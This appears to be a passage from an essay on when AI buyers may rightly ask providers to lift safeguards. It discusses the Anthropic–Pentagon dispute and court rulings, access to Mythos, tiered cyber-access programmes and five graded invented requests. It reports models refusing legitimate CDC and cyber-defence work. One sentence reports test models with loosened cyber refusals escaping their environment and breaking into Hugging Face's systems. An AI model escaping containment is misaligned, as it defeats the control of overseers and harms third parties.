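That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform the department runs. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them, but not those two restrictions.

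From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The emails became public on 30 June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, notes that the argument was more about whether an AI company can bar the military from certain uses of its models than about access to Claude. Amodei wrote that Claude wasn't safe for either use, and that he based his proposals on knowledge of how the models fail, not on doubts about the department's expertise. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of "all lawful use cases". Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

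The department was asking for general permission, not for help with a particular operation. It denied wanting Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If that was true, the limits would have had little effect on its work at the time, but it might still have objected to letting a provider decide which uses they covered.

The department also complained that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. He later described this as claiming "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policy. The offer was a strange thing to hold against Anthropic, because a ban with possible exceptions is less strict than a ban without them,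 though a commander would understandably not want to call a software company during an attack.

### Who should set the limits?

Because a buyer's fault here is derivative, the department's request was wrong only if Anthropic would have been wrong to grant it.

The department argues that the law and elected leaders should decide what the military may do, not an unelected company like Anthropic. Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a milder version of the argument. It says that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of a critical product. Commanders who plan around a tool need to know that it will be available.

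Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. On weapons, it argued that Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be very serious. A manufacturer is usually well placed to judge this, although the department also tests each new model before using it. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law wasn't written to deal with. For example, a list of the cars parked outside one church on one Sunday reveals very little, but a system that combines millions of such lists could work out where most people worship, and the law might not forbid any single step.

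If Anthropic is right about that gap in the law, a buyer could keep a promise to obey the law and still use the model in the ways that worry the company, because "all lawful uses" includes them. If the law already forbids the dangerous kinds of surveillance, Anthropic's limit adds little, and there was little wrong with asking the company to remove it.

Congress would be best placed to fill any gap. Until it does, a company that won't sell a product for a certain use isn't making law for anyone else, because the department can buy from another. The department would have a stronger complaint if every capable provider imposed the same limits, because a few companies would then be setting military policy. But Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers.

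Unlike the four invented buyers, a government can also claim to represent the people at risk. Buyer A endangers strangers for its own convenience, while an elected government answers to the Americans it might watch. I don't think this helps the department's case much, because limits on surveillance exist partly to protect people from their own government, and foreigners whom an autonomous weapon might hit by mistake have no vote.

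If the request was wrong, ignorance doesn't excuse the department either. It made the request after Amodei had explained in detail what the limits were for, and Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable".

### From a request to a threat

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other federal agency. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

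Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some of them six months to phase the products out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The department formally designated Anthropic on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

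It would be hard to criticise the department for threatening only to take its business elsewhere. Any customer may do that, and Amodei had offered to make leaving easy. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Lin said at a hearing in March that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it could "just stop using Claude". A threat to leave is still on the fifth step of the scale, but the buyer is threatening something it is free to do without warning. If the threat is wrong, it is because of what the buyer is trying to achieve.

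The powers Hegseth threatened to use put far more pressure on Anthropic than the contract did. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, spread evenly over two years. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they stayed in place, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

Most of that money would have come from other customers. One company that was paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what might happen to them if they stayed. To the provider, these customers look like the D firms, each taking a little money away, but they may have had no opinion about surveillance or weapons. Market pressure of this kind usually arises without anyone directing it, but a government can create it by order.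 A firm that drops a supplier because the government told it to deserves little blame for the added pressure, and the officials who gave the order deserve much more.

Hegseth's two threats were also hard to reconcile. Designating Anthropic a supply chain risk implies that its software endangers national security, while invoking the Defense Production Act would have implied that the software was essential. A department that really feared sabotage would hardly force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying it, even if it thought Claude was useful as well as risky.

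Blame for using state power in this way doesn't depend on whether the limits were good. Suppose a health inspector tells a restaurant that he will close it unless it gives him the table by the window. Wanting the table is fine, and so is closing a dirty kitchen, but he is using a power meant to protect diners to get something for himself. Similarly, even if Anthropic should have dropped both limits, the department would have been wrong to use a law against sabotage to win a contract negotiation. If it sincerely judged that Anthropic was a security risk, it wasn't using the law that way. The two courts that heard Anthropic's claims disagreed about that.

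### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it two to one.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did Hegseth use? | A 2010 law on military information systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
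| What makes a supplier a risk? | The danger that an adversary will secretly sabotage or subvert a system | The danger that a supplier will manipulate its product, even without malice |
| Why did the department act? | To make an example of Anthropic for its public criticism | Because the contract negotiations had failed |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic had no warning and no chance to answer the evidence | Yes, given the urgency and the chance Anthropic had to respond |
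| What happened to the designation? | The court struck it down | The court upheld it |

Judge Lin thought the government's evidence was very thin. The government based its whole rationale on a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The department's rules called for an assessment by its intelligence under secretary instead. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government later conceded that Anthropic couldn't access the model once the department had installed it. Judge Lin also noted that the two limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the department calling them a security risk.

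The judge distinguished the government's power as a customer from its power as a sovereign. As a customer, the department could choose any supplier, and her orders never required it to keep using Claude. But a customer can't ban other companies from dealing with a supplier because of a dispute. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

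The D.C. Circuit was more worried about what the limits might do in wartime. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, and found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation. Judge Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had already sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May.

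The majority's explanation doesn't clear the department of everything. On that explanation, the department was responding to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, rather than to what the company had said in public. The same three judges had written in April that the refusal was the impetus for the designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). So on the account that favours the department, it asked for something, said what would happen if Anthropic refused, and then did it. The D.C. Circuit held that this was lawful, but lawful pressure can still be unfair, as it arguably was to the shipwrights in *Allen v Flood*.

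Judge Lin objected to how the government treated Anthropic after it refused, but she accepted that the department could insist on its own terms and buy elsewhere. Her ruling therefore doesn't show that the original request was wrong either. Neither court had to decide whether Claude should do the two things Anthropic had forbidden.

The case isn't over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's objection that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also argued companies could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Foretek (2026) reports that the government saw no legal questions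 broad enough for the full court to settle.

Courts rarely grant such requests, but two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably hear this one. The D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The department hadn't softened by 20 November, when Michael told the television channel CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. In remarks quoted in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), on the website Freedom Bunker, he complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Both restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court record. If those are now Anthropic's terms for the military, the dispute has grown; otherwise, Michael made the company sound stricter than it was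 when he negotiated with it.

### What did the other providers accept?

On 9 January, while talks with Anthropic continued, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's contracts for AI services. In February he told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised the same concerns.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The court record contains only a hostile description of that agreement's terms. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei wrote that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so his opinion isn't good evidence of how well that layer works. A technical safeguard might protect people better than Anthropic's limits, which Anthropic couldn't enforce.

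Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

A customer that makes the same request of every provider does more to weaken safeguards than one that singles out a provider, though it may seem less blameworthy because it has nothing against any of them. If A asks one provider to drop a block, other providers can keep theirs and compete for customers who value them. If the largest customer in a market writes the request into every contract, each provider knows that the others face it too and that whoever refuses may be the only one to lose the business. Hegseth's remark about his other suppliers worked much like the bid in the A&P buyer's pocket.

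A standard clause also has some advantages. It treats companies equally, doesn't depend on personal connections, and creates a public document that voters and legislators can debate. An improper private favour to one department would be much harder to find.

### An exception for disease control

The same court record contains a much quieter case from 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the government and its own partners so the agency could use Claude in a way suited to its mission and expertise. The record contains no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result.

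This is how an exception ought to work. A public health agency has good reasons to ask questions that a provider might not want to answer for everyone, and an exception for the agency leaves the safeguard in place for other people. The agency presumably wanted to do its job rather than get rid of the safeguard, and nobody threatened anyone.

The government's lawyers later cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic, and the D.C. Circuit also mentioned earlier refusals by the model, although Anthropic had since resolved them. A provider that blocks too much, hears about it and makes a sensible exception has done what we would want. But if the original block can still count against the provider a year later, it may prefer not to have the block at all.

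### Asking for Mythos

The main safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview was its limited release. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an initiative to deploy the model for defensive cybersecurity. A buyer who wanted Mythos therefore had to be included in that release or persuade Anthropic to release the model more widely or sooner.

Several US agencies were interested in Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic briefed senior officials on it before releasing it outside the company, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together. Around then, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it. Seven weeks earlier, the president had ordered every agency to stop using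 Anthropic's products, but Judge Lin suspended that order in March.

The record doesn't show which agencies asked for Mythos and which accepted an offer. The difference probably doesn't affect whether they did anything wrong, because an agency that patches its systems with a model the provider has chosen to share isn't pressing anyone to drop a safeguard.

In May, Michael was still calling Anthropic a risk, but he told CNBC that Mythos was a "separate national security moment" because it could find and patch security flaws. Judge Lin thought the government's interest in Mythos undermined its claim to fear sabotage, but the D.C. Circuit wasn't persuaded by this kind of evidence. An agency might reasonably use a supplier it distrusts to deal with an emergency, but it would be strange to choose that supplier for security work if the agency thought it might poison its software.

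Suppose a central bank now asks for Mythos so that it can check the payment system for flaws. This is a better motive than convenience, because the bank wants to protect people whose accounts and wages pass through that system. The defensive purpose also makes it more likely that Anthropic would be right to agree. A criminal may find the flaws before anyone fixes them, so a delay meant to protect the public can also leave it exposed, and the bank's customers may gain a lot if the bank gets the model early. None of the earlier examples had this feature. A farm's neighbours, for instance, gain nothing from careless spraying.

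A good purpose doesn't make the model harmless, however. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Each new organisation with access also adds employees who might misuse the model and passwords that someone might steal. Giving Mythos to a central bank with excellent motives but poor security could be worse than giving it to a software company that only wants to make money.

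The bank's blame also depends on how much it asks for. If it applies to the programme and is willing to wait for the usual checks, it leaves the safeguard as strong as before. If it asks Anthropic to skip the checks because a rival already has access, its defensive purpose is a weaker excuse, since the checks are meant to keep the model with defenders. If it asks Anthropic to release Mythos to everyone, attackers would get it on the same day. The bank could still argue for this in good faith, since thousands of small banks and hospitals have flaws to fix and may never get into a limited programme. But it would have to show that they could fix those flaws faster than criminals could use them.

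### Why we rarely see private requests

Much less is public about what private companies ask for. A large bank may well have asked a provider to loosen a filter or bring a launch forward, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

The Pentagon case shows how unusual the circumstances have to be for a buyer's requests to become public. During the talks, newspapers relied on unnamed sources, and the emails came out only because the two sides ended up in court. When companies disagree over a filter, they either sign the contract or don't, and they seldom sue each other.

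Both sides also have reasons to keep quiet. The customer doesn't want a headline about the safety measure it tried to remove, and the provider doesn't want every other customer to ask for the same exception. If the exception concerns security, publishing it might also show attackers whose account is worth stealing. A request to hurry a release leaves even less trace, because a provider that launches two weeks early needn't tell anyone it had planned to wait.

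The private requests that appear in public often come from people with little influence. The developer who complained about cyber blocks on the Cursor forum and the Microsoft customer whose form was rejected probably posted online because they had no senior manager to call. Both are more like C than A. A customer with $6 million to spend can raise the matter by phone, and if the provider agrees, the only visible sign may be a model that refuses a little less often.

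## When is it acceptable to ask for a safeguard to be lifted?

Sometimes a provider ought to lift a safeguard, and the arguments against asking don't cover those cases because they all assumed it ought to stay. A nurse who asks how much paracetamol would poison a toddler types much the same words as someone who means to poison one, so a filter that stops the poisoner may also stop the nurse. The provider may not learn that it is blocking nurses until a hospital complains.

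Providers admit that their safeguards make this kind of mistake. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its screening of cybersecurity requests can also block legitimate defensive work. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many people who defend computer systems were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, being blocked doesn't by itself mean that a customer has broken the rules.

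### Complaining and leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1980) wrote that a dissatisfied customer can leave a supplier, which he called exit, or complain in the hope that it will improve, which he called voice. He thought economists had neglected voice, partly because they overlooked how little a supplier may know about its own service. His example was day care, which parents wanted before anyone really knew how to provide it well, so the people running it had to learn as they went. A parent who explains that her son comes home hungry tells them what to fix, which they might not learn if she silently moved him elsewhere. Departures may not even reveal that customers are unhappy, because if several suppliers are equally bad and customers keep moving between them, each gains customers as fast as it loses them.

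AI safeguards are at a similar stage. The provider knows more than its customers about misuse, but a hospital knows more about which questions pharmacists ask, and a request brings the two kinds of knowledge together. The provider can check the hospital's reasons, refuse, or offer something narrower. The letter stays on file, so people can later find out who wanted the block removed and why. If a customer leaves silently, as buyer B did, the provider gets none of this and may even loosen the wrong safeguard.

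A customer can also choose how hard to press. Hirschman, quoted in First Things' *Exit and Voice*, observes that voice "can be graduated", from faint grumbling to violent protest, whereas a customer either leaves or doesn't.

Leaving can also look more innocent than it is. Hirschman quotes advice from a book on ethical investing that universities should sell their shares in a company only after other attempts to correct a serious wrong have failed. According to the book, selling tends to involve "illusions about moral purity". A customer that silently leaves over a good block may have a similar illusion, because the lost revenue still puts pressure on the provider to drop the block.

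This is a strong case for asking, but it has a gap. Hirschman expected customers to complain about a health hazard, whereas a customer who wants a safeguard lifted is complaining about a protection. The people it protects may not know it exists, and they don't write to the provider about frauds that never happened to them. A provider that learns only from its customers will therefore hear far more about blocks that are too strict than about blocks that are too loose. So even though requests are good evidence that a safeguard gets in the way, they are poor evidence that the provider can safely remove it.

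The case is weaker still if the customer threatens to leave. Hirschman (2008), in *Exit and voice*, noted that exit and voice aren't mutually exclusive, and a customer that writes "drop the block or we close the account" uses both. The customer still explains what it wants, and its letter still goes on file. But a provider that refuses now loses as much as it would if the customer left silently, and the customer has told it exactly how to avoid the loss.

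Some warnings are fair, though. If a customer can't do its work with the block in place and will have to leave in March, the provider is better off knowing in January. This is a warning rather than a threat because the customer would leave anyway, for its own reasons. Many customers can't easily leave. Hirschman points out that a firm may have spent considerable time and money teaching a specialised supplier what it needs, and would have to start again with another. A company that has built its software around one model is in a similar position, so its request puts less pressure on the provider.

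### How providers consider exceptions

A published procedure can reduce the pressure a request creates, because the provider has decided in advance what counts as a good reason. Under its criteria for government customers, dated 16 March 2026, Anthropic considers whether its models suit the proposed use, what the law authorises the agency to do, and whether the agency is willing to keep discussing the matter. It also considers the protections against misuse and mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has.

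The policy covers only models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the levels Anthropic uses to match protections to a model's dangers. The usual bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations still apply. The agency's spending is not among the criteria. The criteria don't cover everything governments have obtained, since the Pentagon's terms also permitted offensive cyber operations.

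Security work is harder to judge. A penetration tester breaks into a company's systems with its permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The tester and the criminal may send a model the same request, so the provider has to check who is asking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, reorganised in October 2026, and OpenAI's Daybreak both verify users in tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work for which the provider loosens its safeguards |
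|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-ins and the tools for them |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Much the same as Defense Access |
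| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and controlled research into flaws |

Anthropic checks every applicant's identity and asks for a description of the work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access also needs independent evidence of its competence, such as a recognised accreditation. A small firm without one can instead show that it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and has done this work recently. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review each organisation together. OpenAI also reviews each application, and warns that a purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee access. A customer in C's position, with $3,000 to spend, can therefore have a request considered by either company.

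Lifting safeguards can greatly change what a model will do. OpenAI tested how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as getting round a login. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model completed 1.5 per cent of them with the usual safeguards and 2 per cent with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only through Daybreak Red, completed 95 per cent. An earlier cyber model had completed 57.3 per cent, and OpenAI presented the increase as an answer to researchers who had complained of persistent refusals. We can't tell from these figures how many of the refusals were mistakes, because whether a request is harmless depends on who sends it, but they do show how much OpenAI now relies on vetting users.

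Both companies keep some control after approving a customer. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier, and its safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay on. It normally keeps customers' data so it can look for misuse, and limits Red Team Access to 75 people per organisation and Specialized Access to 25. Neither company lets customers extend their access to outside clients without separate approval. The looser settings in OpenAI's Daybreak stay off until the customer turns them on. Even so, OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

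Safeguards can still block approved customers. In an approval email in September, Anthropic (2026) told one customer how to report a suspected mistake using a form, and said that such reports help it refine the safeguards. Reporting a mistake this way is voice in Hirschman's sense. The main drawback is the wait. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks but is currently taking longer because of high demand, and a firm with an urgent job may go to a rival.

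### What makes a request better or worse

Vetting works only if the buyer is truthful about what it intends to do. An application can mislead by omission. A security firm might accurately describe the tests it runs on its own network but leave out that it also plans to sell the service to clients. The provider would then be approving a use it hadn't examined, and probably a riskier one.

An exception for one vetted user usually puts fewer people at risk than lifting the block for everyone. But if the filter wrongly blocks nurses' questions, an exception for one hospital leaves the mistake in place at every other hospital. Narrow exceptions can also favour customers with good connections. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) quotes a senior Federal Reserve official who said that banks of all sizes were worried about access to the model. When a safeguard is a mistake, asking for it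 to be corrected for everyone is more public-spirited than asking for an exception.

Whether a request is acceptable also depends on who bears the risk. A company that wants help attacking its own isolated test server mostly endangers itself, and it has agreed to that. But tests can spread to other systems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*, OpenAI was testing models with reduced cyber refusals when they escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was running its own test, not granting a customer an exception, but a customer's test could go wrong in a similar way.

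A buyer can offset some of the risk by replacing the safeguard with another protection. If a pharmacist checks every dose before a patient gets it, the hospital depends less on the model's filter. A promise to be careful does much less to reduce the risk, since the buyer presumably meant to be careful anyway.

The provider should also be free to refuse. If a large customer would stay even after a refusal, it can help by saying so in writing. It gives up only bargaining power, which it shouldn't be using on a safety question.

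Finally, a buyer should be willing to let the right people see its request, including the provider's safety staff and its own board. It needn't publish details that would help an attacker. But a buyer that asks an account manager to keep its request from the safety team usually expects that team to object.

Strength in one of these features can't always offset weakness in another. Good protections can make a riskier exception reasonable, but a narrow scope doesn't make up for a lie about the use, because the provider can't judge the scope or the risk without knowing the use. The buyer doesn't have to know whether the safeguard is a good one before asking. "Could you check whether this block should apply to us?" is an acceptable question even if the answer turns out to be no.

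### Five requests

These requests are invented.

1. A hospital sends the provider forty questions about overdoses that the model refused to answer for its pharmacists. It asks whether the filter is working as intended, and suggests an exception for staff who log in with hospital accounts.
2. A security firm applies for looser cyber blocks so that it can test its clients' systems. It has each client's written permission and tells the provider that the work is for clients.
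3. A publisher of crime novels posts an open letter asking the provider to drop its filter on poisons for everyone. It includes some harmless passages that the filter blocked, but it hasn't considered what else the filter might be stopping.
4. A debt collector asks for an exception to a block on unmasking anonymous accounts. It says that it is investigating fraud, but it mostly wants to find people who have moved without paying.
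5. A retailer that spends $40 million a year wants a new model in time for Christmas. Its chief executive telephones the provider's and demands that the safety tests end four weeks early, or the retailer will cancel its contract. He asks that the call stay between them.

| | Hospital | Security firm | Publisher | Debt collector | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful about the use? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
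| Scope | One hospital's pharmacists | One firm | Everyone | One firm | Everyone |
| Who bears the risk? | Mainly its patients | Clients who agreed, and perhaps others | Strangers | The people it is looking for | Strangers |
| Replacement protections | Pharmacists check each dose | Vetting and monitoring | None | None | None |
| Can the provider refuse freely? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by risking $40 million |
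| Open? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Grade | Good | Good, if the firm passes the checks | Fair | Bad | Worst |

The hospital would arguably be wrong not to ask, because patients may suffer if its pharmacists can't get an answer. If the provider finds that some of the questions are too dangerous, the hospital has done no harm by asking. The security firm's request is nearly as good, but without the sentence about clients, its grade would fall to the debt collector's.

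The publisher asks for far more than the debt collector does, yet its request is better because the provider can easily refuse it, and anyone who knows about poisoning cases can read the letter and object. The publisher was wrong to think only about its own novels. It could have asked for a filter that is better at distinguishing a murder scene from instructions.

The debt collector may be right that the block gets in its way. But if it had told the truth, the provider could have weighed the collector's interest in being paid against the safety of the people the collector wanted to find, one of whom may be hiding from a violent husband.

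The retailer is at least honest with the provider, but its request is still the worst, because of the threat and because it wants a test cut short. A provider that lifts a filter knows roughly what the filter was stopping, but nobody knows what the rest of a test would have found. The last four weeks may only repeat earlier work, in which case the provider might be right to drop them, but the retailer didn't ask whether they do. It could have offered to pay for more testers, or kept using the old model until January.

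### After the provider answers

A buyer that gets an exception takes over part of the safeguard's job. For example, OpenAI's terms for approved cyber customers require them to tell OpenAI if the information in their application changes, give access only to staff who need it, and immediately report any suspected misuse. If a customer breaks the terms and a third party claims compensation from OpenAI, the customer must cover the cost.

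These terms do not cover every harm. Suppose the security firm keeps to every rule, but one of its tests crashes the telephones of a clinic that shares a network with the client. The firm may not be to blame, but it should probably still help the clinic, because it was paid for the test while the clinic only shared the risk. A buyer should also give up an exception it no longer needs, because a thief could still steal the unused access.

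A buyer whose request fails may ask why and try again. Anthropic lets unsuccessful cyber applicants reapply after seven days, and recommends reapplying if something has changed or they have stronger evidence. The buyer may also go to a rival that suits it better, though, like B, it would have to consider the pressure that puts on the provider. But it shouldn't evade the refusal by opening a second account, which Anthropic's policy forbids.

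Buyers sometimes change their minds about a request. If the request was an honest mistake, the buyer bears little blame and only needs to correct what it said. If the request was wrong, withdrawing it doesn't change the fact that the buyer made it, but it may prevent the harm. Backing out is simple when the exception is for one customer. Anthropic doesn't let applicants cancel a cyber application after sending it, but on most of its products an approved customer still has to turn the access on, so a buyer with second thoughts can leave it off.

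A request to change a safeguard for everyone is harder to take back, because someone at the provider may already be repeating the buyer's arguments. The buyer should explain to the same people why it was wrong, at least as firmly as it made the request. It deserves less credit if it withdraws only because a journalist has called, like the fruit grower who backs out because of an inspector.

Timing matters most to the people at risk. If the retailer takes back its request while the tests are still running, the provider can finish them. If the model is already on sale, the retailer should stop using it until the tests are done, and tell the provider that it will remain a customer even if the model has to be withdrawn.
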